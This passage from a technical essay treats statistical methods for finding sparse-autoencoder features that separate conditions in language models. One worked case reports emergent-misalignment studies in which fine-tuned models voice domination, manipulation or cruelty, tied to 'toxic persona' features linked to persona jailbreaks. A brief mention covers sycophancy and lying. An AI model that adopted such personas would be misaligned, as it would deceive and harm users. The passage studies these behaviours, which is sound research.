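Each feature ranks first on at least one score. The rare feature has the largest mean difference because a single value of 20 counts as much as twenty values of 1, but it is inactive on 95% of the prompts in A. In a refusal study, it might respond to five requests about poison. The constant feature separates the conditions perfectly but does not stand out on either frequency score. The rare feature's infinite ratio is also a problem. One remedy is to add one to each count before dividing, which gives 6 for the rare feature and about 7.4 for the common one, so the common feature now ranks higher.

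A regime is meant to be a state that many inputs share. The mean difference and the ratio can rank a feature at the top because of a few prompts, so AUROC, Cohen's d and the frequency difference are better suited to claims about regimes.

The difference cosine behaves differently again. The decoder is linear, so the difference between the average reconstructions is the sum of $\delta_j d_j$ over all features (provided the researcher used one token, or averaged over tokens). If the decoder directions have length one, then

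$$\Delta\mu \cdot d_i = \delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i) + \Delta e \cdot d_i$$

The cosine is proportional to this sum, so a feature's score includes its own mean difference, part of the difference in every feature that overlaps with it, and part of whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Feature 2 of the toy SAE could therefore rank near the top without firing.

Studies use different scores to select features. Kantamneni and colleagues take those with the largest absolute mean difference. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by frequency difference, counting a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the prompt. It keeps the top 300 and then discards those that barely change the model's output when clamped to a fixed value.

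Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four ways of scoring features by using the top-ranked ones to steer two base models. On a sentiment task, features chosen by mutual information (how much a feature's activation reveals about the model's behaviour) had the highest success rate on Llama 2 7B, at 65.6%, and the lowest on Gemma 2 2B, at 44.4%. They also kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the real top 100, as one would expect if the ranks in this range carry little information. Liu and colleagues point to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar features, only some of which score well. So a feature's absence from the top 100 is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

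### A worked case: misaligned personas

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code sometimes produces fantasies about world domination when asked about something else. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To study it, they compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, so that prompt wording doesn't differ between the two conditions.

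Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on bad medical advice. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the medical questions from the training data, averaged the activations at the last template token, and subtracted one average from the other at each layer. They had already trained SAEs with 131,072 features on every fourth layer of the original chat models, using about 70% general text and 30% real chats. At each of these layers, they ranked the features by the cosine between their decoder directions and the difference in means, without using encoder activations, and kept the top 200.

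To choose a layer, they steered the model with each of these features and measured how far the probability of the misaligned answer moved on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. The strongest effects lay around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. This test is cheap but crude, as they acknowledge, because a feature that merely favours the letter A could score well. They then went through the top 200 features at Llama's layer 11 and Qwen's layer 15 by hand, with the help of labels from the language model Claude, and picked ten for each model. Four of them show the range:

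| Model and layer | Feature | Cosine | Fires on | Answers under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 | 16205 | 0.090 | Manipulation and abusive relationships | Talk of controlling people |
| Llama, 11 | 87027 | 0.081 | Jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil persona | Plans for chaos and destruction |
| Llama, 11 | 110281 | 0.080 | Requests for nonsense | Elaborate absurdities |
| Qwen, 15 | 129593 | 0.087 | Descriptions of cruelty and torture | Pleasure in causing pain |

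The highest cosine between any of the twenty chosen features' directions and the difference in means is only 0.141, so that feature's direction accounts for about 2% of the difference's squared length. Removing all ten features at one layer reduced the rate of misaligned answers considerably but not to zero, so the ten are at most part of the mechanism.

Part of the shift comes from fine-tuning in general. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned a model on good medical advice as a control, the same features rose, though by less. They found this surprising and tentatively suggested that chat models normally suppress these features and any fine-tuning weakens that suppression a little. The ranking was fairly stable when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, all three runs shared 145 of the top 200 features, including all ten chosen ones. In Qwen, they shared 158, including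 only five of the ten chosen ones.

Arditi and Chen stopped this work when they learned of a similar, larger study at OpenAI, and they present theirs as a partial replication. The OpenAI study is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on various sets of wrong advice and insecure code. Their SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on general text, using activations from the base model's middle layer. They ran 44 prompts that can draw out misaligned answers and averaged each feature's activation over every token outside the system message. They then ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. This ranking uses the mean difference, whereas Arditi and Chen used the difference cosine.

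Wang and colleagues used the ranking as a coarse filter. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 with the strongest effect. They then tuned the strength for each, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and ended with ten features. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Its peak activation distinguishes such jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

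Of the ten features on the final list, the toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A researcher who read only the top nine features would have missed all ten. The ranking also depends on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 44 prompts with examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

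Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with the good-advice problem by using good advice as the baseline. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on harmful advice and on good advice from the same field, then subtracted the good-advice feature activations from the harmful-advice ones. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases still had no evident connection with alignment, and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. They used the labels to choose 126 features across the four models, and 25 of these induced misaligned answers when steered. A feature's rank by activation shift did not predict its steering effect.

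They then drew 50 features at random from the same top 200 in each of three models. At the best coherent strength, these produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So the score only shortened the list of candidates, and much of the selection depended on reading the descriptions. Three of the four effective Llama features matched ones that Arditi and Chen had reported using a different score and different prompts. But both studies used the same SAEs, so the match is not evidence that another SAE would yield these features.

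### A set of features for one instruction

In the persona studies, a single feature could change the model's behaviour, but He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAIF* that following an instruction takes several. They studied instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models using 800 pairs of prompts per instruction, each pair containing the same text with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French". To avoid features tied to one phrasing, they wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese.

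Their score is the share of pairs in which a feature fires with the instruction and not without it:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[z_{i,p}^{\text{with}} > 0 \ \text{and}\ z_{i,p}^{\text{without}} = 0\right]$$

The pairing controls for the text, but the formula leaves out pairs in which the feature fires only without the instruction. A feature that fires at random on half of all prompts would score about 0.25, even though its frequency difference is zero.

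He and colleagues then left the instruction out and added the top $k$ features to the activations, each at its average strength. For translation into French, neither the single top feature nor a feature that fires on mentions of languages and translation ever produced a translation. Accuracy stayed near zero for the smallest sets, improved at around ten features, and peaked at fifteen, where about 25% of answers followed the instruction fully and about 70% at least loosely. Both figures fell when more features were added.

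This is limited evidence that a set of features is necessary, because adding features also increased the total change in the activations. A fairer test would raise the strength of one feature to match the combined effect of fifteen, as Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of each feature separately. The loose measure is also lenient, since it counted as a success one answer that introduced a French translation and then continued in English. He and colleagues also steered at the last layer, where a feature can raise the probability of French words almost directly. When they steered one layer earlier, loose accuracy dropped from 64% to 33%.

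### Is the autoencoder needed?

The difference in means and a linear probe each give a direction that separates two conditions, and neither requires an SAE. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features, had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept, and tested whether each method could detect the concept and steer the model towards it. A language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 for including the concept, answering the question and staying fluent.

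| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the best training AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the SAE's poor detection performance comes from choosing features by their labels. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature by its AUROC on 144 training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the simple methods, but steering did not improve. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which also used Gemma 2 models, offers an explanation. The features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that push the output towards it, and selecting features for their effect on the output makes steering much more effective. A high contrast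 score is therefore a poor guide to how a feature affects the output.

GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote most of the texts without it. A detector based on word counts could therefore score well partly by detecting who wrote a text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features in conditions where they should help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift in the kind of prompt. They worked with base models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, and trained probes on up to 128 SAE features with the largest mean differences between classes. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations. Adding the SAE probes to the methods they could choose from gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

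Their check on pooling shows that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. When both methods read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens while the baseline still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use every token, through a learned weighting.

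Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a more favourable result for SAE features. They tested Gemma 2 models, one of them instruction-tuned, on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. They summed each feature over all tokens and converted the sum to a binary value. A classifier using these values often beat a probe on the raw activations, but the probe used only the last token, so the advantage may come from pooling. The classifier also used the full set of features, so the result does not show that a few features can characterise a condition.

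Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of these negative results but dispute how widely they apply. In AxBench and in the probing study, the researcher names a concept and tests whether the method can detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already have in mind, such as the properties of a headline that predict clicks. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts to search, without the labelled examples of a known concept that a probe needs.

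The persona studies fit this argument. A difference in means can separate a misaligned model from the original, but it does not break that difference down into sarcasm, villainy and manipulation. Few people would have thought to train a sarcasm probe on a model that gave bad car advice. Wang and colleagues report from experience, without having measured it, that SAEs gave them results faster than simpler methods did.

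The advantage over probes is one of degree, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. They could have found this flaw without an SAE, because an ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over general text. But an SAE gives researchers a list of separate features to check, while a probe gives them only one direction to interpret. In a refusal study, the list might include features for harmful subject matter, apologies and the style of safety benchmarks, and the researcher could write new prompts that vary each one separately.

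## How many separating features would appear by chance?

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. During the scan, the researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between viewing photographs and resting. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even at much looser thresholds.

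A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions do not really differ. At a threshold of 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance, or about 8 of the salmon's 8,064. The scan produced twice that many, which is unremarkable because neighbouring voxels are similar and so tend to pass the threshold together.

A comparison of SAE features runs the same risk, with features in place of voxels. If a researcher tests 16,384 features at a threshold of 0.05, about 819 will pass by chance at one layer. Over the 26 layers of a model like Gemma 3 1B, about 21,300 will pass. These figures assume that each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. The real number is usually lower because a feature that fires on hardly any prompt cannot pass. Even so, it can far exceed the few dozen features that a researcher will read.

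### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 becomes 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ for 16,384 features, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ across 26 layers of 16,384 features each. This keeps the chance of any false positives in the whole analysis at or below 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure makes a weaker promise and finds more. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared significant. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $0.05 \times i/m$. The last p-value in the list to pass its own threshold sets the cut-off, and every feature up to that rank counts as a finding. Here is the procedure for eight features:

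| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

Without correction, five features pass. Bonferroni keeps only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the first four, because the fourth is the last feature whose p-value falls below its threshold. This includes the third feature, even though its p-value is above its own threshold.

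The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over repetitions of the whole experiment. If a study identifies 100 separating features at an FDR of 0.05, about five should be false positives, but any one list may contain none or twenty.

The guarantee a study needs depends on how it will use its list of features. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that separate failed from successful trials of GPT-2 small, a base model, on a sentence-completion task. They planned to interpret each significant feature by hand, so they wanted stricter control than the FDR gives and chose Holm's method. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and always passes at least as many features. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed. The FDR suits a study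 that will test its list again on new prompts, since a few false entries then do little harm.

### When features are correlated

SAE features are not independent, because of feature splitting and, in a TopK SAE, the limit on how many features can be active at once. Bonferroni is valid under any kind of dependence, but it is needlessly strict when many features are near-copies of each other. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020), which treats explaining a model's predictions as a multiple-testing problem, describes when the alternatives apply. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for a large class of positively dependent ones. Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid under arbitrary dependence and divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of features tested. For 16,384 features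 this sum is about 10.3, and the procedure would keep only the first feature in the table above.

A permutation test with the maximum statistic learns the dependence from the data. The researcher shuffles the condition labels among the prompts, leaving each prompt's feature values together so that the correlations between features survive. They then recompute the score of every feature and write down only the largest in absolute value, $M_b$. After $B$ shuffles, a feature with the observed score $T_j$ gets the p-value

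$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |T_j|\}}{B + 1}.$$

The test compares each feature with the strongest result that chance produces among all 16,384, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies with no further division. If a hundred features are near-copies, they produce nearly the same maximum as one feature would, so the test does not correct for them as a hundred separate features. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses this formula with 499,999 shuffles to audit language-model failures. It also notes that the guarantee covers only the case where no feature differs between the conditions. When some do, protecting the others from false positives requires further assumptions.

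Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the test to instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They drew 100 answers to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. They compared introspective answers that contained words from a philosophical vocabulary with the answers to practical prompts. The largest mean difference for any feature was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

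### When there are too few prompts

A study can have too few prompts for any feature to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test, however well the feature separates the conditions. Suppose a researcher has 10 prompts in each condition and computes an exact permutation p-value for each feature. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 prompts into two groups of 10. If the real division gives the largest difference, swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/184,756, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The Bonferroni threshold for one layer is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, so even a feature with the value 50 on every prompt in one condition and zero on every prompt in the other would fail.

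| Prompts per condition | Smallest two-sided p-value | Can pass at one layer? | Can pass over 26 layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | no | no |
| 11 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | no |
| 13 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | yes | no |
| 14 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | yes | yes |

If a researcher samples shuffles at random instead of using all of them, the number sampled similarly limits how small a p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for one layer takes about 328,000 shuffles.

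The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can overcome the limit if enough features separate the conditions perfectly. With 10 prompts per condition, four features at the smallest possible p-value are enough at one layer, since the threshold at rank 4 is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Testing all 26 layers together requires 93 such features.

The maximum-statistic test avoids the problem more generally. Its smallest possible p-value is also 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the p-value only has to fall below 0.05. But the test works only if the score measures how far apart the conditions are. AUROC stops at 1 once the conditions no longer overlap. With 10 prompts per condition and 16,384 independent features without ties, about 16% of shuffles would produce some feature with an AUROC of 1, so a perfect AUROC in the real data would have a p-value of about 0.16. A mean difference has no such ceiling, so a feature that jumps from 0 to 50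 can score higher than any feature in the shuffled data. However, features with large activations dominate the maximum, and a feature that always stays below 1 has little chance of reaching significance.

A t-test can also give tiny p-values on small samples, but these depend on an assumption that SAE features violate. The test assumes that the activations in each condition are roughly normal, or that the sample is large enough for their mean to be. Most features are zero on most prompts and occasionally large. The rare feature from the previous section had the value 20 on 5 of 100 prompts in one condition and was zero everywhere else. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p = 0.025 for this feature, while the exact permutation test gives 0.059. If the feature fired on 15 prompts instead of 5, the t-test's p-value would be too large instead of too small, at 6 × 10⁻⁵ compared with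 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ from the exact test.

The two tests disagree far more at very small p-values, where corrected thresholds lie. Suppose a feature has the value 4.9 on five prompts and 5.1 on the other five in one condition, and zero on all ten prompts in the other condition. The t-test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶, eleven orders of magnitude below the smallest the exact test can give with 20 prompts, entirely because it assumes the values are normally distributed.

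Moghadasi and Ghaderi used t-tests and report corrected p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for each of their top ten features. The strongest feature fired on 42 of 61 failed trials and 3 of 239 successful ones, and any test would find that association significant. But the exact values of such small p-values mean little on data like these, and a feature that narrowly passes the t-test might not pass a different one.

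### What counts as one observation

All these tests assume that the researcher knows how many independent observations there are. If Gemma 3 1B writes two stories for each of 12 emotions, producing 24 stories and 14,252 tokens in total, each emotion has about 1,200 tokens. A test that treats those tokens as independent observations will find many features that differ between sadness and happiness, with very small p-values. But the tokens of one story share its characters, setting and plot. If one of the sad stories takes place by the sea, features for water and boats will appear to separate sadness from happiness.

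The claim is about emotions, so the independent observations are the stories. There are only six ways to label two of the four stories sad and the other two happy, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. No feature can show a significant difference between sadness and happiness in this design. The researcher needs more stories, because lengthening the existing ones would not add independent observations.

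A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information the tokens carry. If $n$ tokens come in texts of $t$ tokens each, and two tokens from the same text have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (t-1)\rho}.$$

With about 594 tokens per story and a correlation of only 0.1 between tokens in the same story, the 14,252 tokens are equivalent to about 236 independent ones. As the correlation approaches 1, that number falls to 24, the number of stories.

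Prompts from one template have the same problem. He and colleagues used 800 pairs of prompts but only six wordings, and the number of wordings may matter more for a claim about how a model represents an instruction in general. Similarly, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's roughly 4,000 answers come from only 40 prompts. They shuffled individual answers, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so shuffling whole prompts would have produced larger maxima. The gap between 31.55 and 1.43 is wide enough that it could well remain. But their p-value covers only new answers to the same 40 prompts, and a claim about introspection should also hold for new prompts.

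The remedy is to keep the data's groups together when shuffling labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes how evidence bears on causal questions from a model's internal states, applies the same relabelling to all items built from one scenario. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether activations that carry a person's demographic identity affect a model's predictions of survey answers. The 240 items in each test came from 12 pairs of identities with 20 questions each, so Robbani computed all p-values from the 12 pairs.

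How a permutation test shuffles the scores can reverse its conclusion. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) correlates several internal measures with how well 21 models transfer between languages. One measure has a correlation of 0.839, with p = 0.0001 when the scores are shuffled freely among the models but p = 0.405 when they are shuffled only within model families. Nearly all the evidence for that measure therefore comes from differences between families. Another measure, with a correlation of 0.901, remains significant when the scores are shuffled within families (p = 0.014).

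### Selected features look stronger than they are

A feature ranks at the top partly because it really differs between the conditions and partly because noise in the sample raised its score. On new prompts, the contribution from noise disappears. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and it is large when there are many candidates. Among 16,384 independent features with normally distributed values and no real difference, the strongest will have a Cohen's d of about 0.6 with 100 prompts per condition and about 1.5 with 20, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

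Correcting for multiple tests does not fix this inflation. As Bennett and colleagues explain in the journal version of the salmon study, correction limits how many false findings enter the list, but the effects on the list, including the real ones, are still overestimated.

Robbani measured how much picking the best component inflates the result in Mistral 7B, a base model. At 1,089 places in the network, mostly attention heads, Robbani correlated the model's internal distances between demographic groups with the distances between those groups' real survey answers. For age and political party, the best of 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.74, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. With shuffled groups, the best head still reached 0.34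 to 0.46 in one run out of twenty, so a correlation had to be high to be evidence of more than chance.

Measuring the chosen features on prompts set aside at the start (the test set) removes the inflation in effect sizes, because noise in those prompts had no influence on the selection. This holds provided that the researcher makes every choice on the remaining prompts (the discovery set), including the layer, the pooling rule and the number of features to keep, and measures the chosen features on the test set only once. The correction also becomes milder. If 20 features go forward, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, and an exact test can reach that with six prompts per condition. However, setting prompts aside leaves a smaller discovery set, so the researcher may miss weaker features.

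The data have to be split by independent unit, so that no template appears in both sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further than most in its experiments on subject-verb agreement. It builds 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates and a list of words, and uses separate templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and final confirmation. Dividing ten templates among five stages leaves few for each, however many prompts they generate.

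Some results follow from the selection rule alone, and splitting the data will not detect them. Suppose the researcher with the 24 stories keeps, for each emotion, only the features that appear under no other emotion. The 12 sets then share no features, so the cosine similarity between any two emotions on these features is exactly zero, as it would be with random activations.

### Knockoffs and tests that can stop early

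Two recent methods control the FDR for SAE features without computing a p-value for each. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it cannot carry any information about them beyond what the real features already contain. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier on all the features and all the knockoffs together and computed for each feature

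$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff. If a feature is irrelevant, either weight is equally likely to be the larger, so $W_j$ is as often negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure picks the smallest cut-off $\tau$ for which

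$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q,$$

with $q$ as the target FDR, and keeps the features with $W_j \ge \tau$.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a small base model, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This filter doesn't bias the test because it ignores the labels, but it removes most rare features. At a target FDR of 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or below.

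The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs match the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which has no spike at zero. One of the top ten features fires on only 5.2% of the texts, so a Gaussian copy of it would be easy to tell from the original. The paper's claim that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise also doesn't follow. A feature can miss the cut-off because there was too little data, or because a similar feature already supplied the same information, since the method tests what each feature adds to all the others. The method is therefore better suited to reducing a list full of near-copies than to finding everything that differs between two conditions.

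*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) tests features by ablation, which means running the model with the feature's contribution removed. It replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis that ablating the feature does nothing. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to end with more than one unit, so a large sum is evidence against it. Each new ablated prompt is another bet, and the researcher may stop at any time, whereas with ordinary p-values, adding prompts until the result becomes significant raises the rate of false positives.

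Khera controls the FDR at $\alpha$ over $m$ features with e-BH, which sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $m/(k\alpha)$, and keeps the first $k$. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests, so it doesn't need a correction like the tenfold penalty of Benjamini-Yekutieli.

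On GPT-2 small, Khera's method found 6 features among 89 candidates at a target FDR of 0.05, which required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of them have published interpretations that fit the task, the same kind of sentence completion that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data. Khera's method tests the effect of removing a feature, while knockoffs test its association with a label, so this difference doesn't show that e-values are more sensitive in general. Both results come from base models, and neither method has yet had a comparable trial on a chat model.

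### Does a second test make correction unnecessary?

Many interpretability researchers would say they don't need to estimate how many features would separate the prompts by chance, because they check their features on held-out prompts or by steering and ablation. They are partly right. A feature that separates new prompts from a new source is more convincing than one with a tiny p-value on the original prompts, and Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for discovery when an independent data set will test the result.

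But the second test needs no correction only if it examines a single feature chosen in advance. If 200 features are each tested at a threshold of 0.05, about ten irrelevant ones will pass. Causal tests also need correction when there are many of them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of sycophancy and lying in mostly instruction-tuned models, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to a grid of 18 interventions, and 14 remained significant. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also applied it to its ablations of features that respond to a single token.

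The number of random directions used for comparison also limits how many features a causal test can check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a direction with the effects of ablating 500 random directions, so no p-value can fall below about 0.002. That minimum is low enough for the eight tests in its main analysis, which it corrects with Holm's method. Under Bonferroni, it would be low enough for at most 25 tests. Testing 50 features with the same correction would require about 1,000 random directions.

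*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) provides the best evidence for the researchers' side. It trains SAEs on four layers of Pythia base models and picks the 150 features in each that are most strongly associated with a particular next token. It then ablates each feature on separate text and tests whether predictions of that token worsen more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors. This threshold is not corrected for the number of features. About 182 of 405 selected features (45%) passed the test, compared with 2 of 405 control features with similar activity (0.5%), so chance can explain very few of the successes.

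Here the control features served as a correction by measuring the false-positive rate directly. The result was clear because a large share of the candidates had real effects. If only 10 of 1,000 candidates did, the same false-positive rate of 0.5% would add about five false features, and a third of the final list would be wrong even if the test caught all ten real ones. The study also gives a reason not to stop at the first stage, since more than half of the features with a strong association failed the ablation test. Chance associations don't explain these failures, because the selection rejected all 16 artificial features built to have no meaning.

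### Real differences with the wrong cause

Corrections, permutation tests and data splits address sampling noise, which would change if the researcher drew new prompts in the same way. They don't remove confounds, which are real differences between the conditions other than the one under study. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes this distinction for brain research, separating findings that fail to replicate because they come from noise from findings that replicate but are redundant because known explanations already account for them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that statistical correction was enough to remove the false result in the dead salmon study but won't be enough for language models, where standard methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

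Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared answers that contained certain philosophical words with answers to practical prompts, and averaged each feature's activation over the whole answer. A feature that only detects one of those words would separate the two groups in every new sample, and a permutation test would give it the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found 146 features that separated GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on 300 prompts. The prompts were sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The strongest feature had a Cohen's d of 2.93 between failed and successful trials, and its published label concerns cryptographic keys. The prompts used eight different objects in place of the drink, including "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with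 keys and on 19 of the other 255, and the feature was almost silent except on the word "keys". Removing the feature from the activations did not improve accuracy on the prompts with keys, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the model still failed on most prompts with keys, but other features ranked first. When they left out the prompts with keys, only five features passed the same correction instead of 146. Part of that drop comes from having 19 failures to analyse instead of 61.

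## What must the neutral baseline match?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi could trace their strongest feature to the word "keys" because their prompts differed in little else. Two sets of ordinary chat prompts differ in many ways, and each difference can raise the ranking of the features that respond to it. Researchers try to prevent this with a matched neutral baseline, a comparison set that lacks the property under study but resembles the test prompts in every other respect they can control.

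### What differs between careless prompt sets

| Difference | Why it produces separating features | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A feature's maximum tends to rise with length, and its mean dilutes brief signals | Give both sets the same distribution of lengths |
| Token position | Some features track distance from the start of the text | Put equally long text before the position analysed |
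| Topic | Poems activate poetry features, whatever the user wants done with them | Use the same subjects in both sets |
| Register | Chatty, formal and emotional writing each have their own features | Write both sets in the same style |
| Punctuation | Features can respond to exclamation marks, full stops or line breaks | Use the same marks in the same places |
| Language | Features can respond to a phrase in one language only | Use the same language, or the same mix |
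| Chat template | A system prompt or a missing marker changes every later activation | Use an identical template |
| Particular words | A feature can respond to one word that is common in one set | Use the word in both sets, or vary it |

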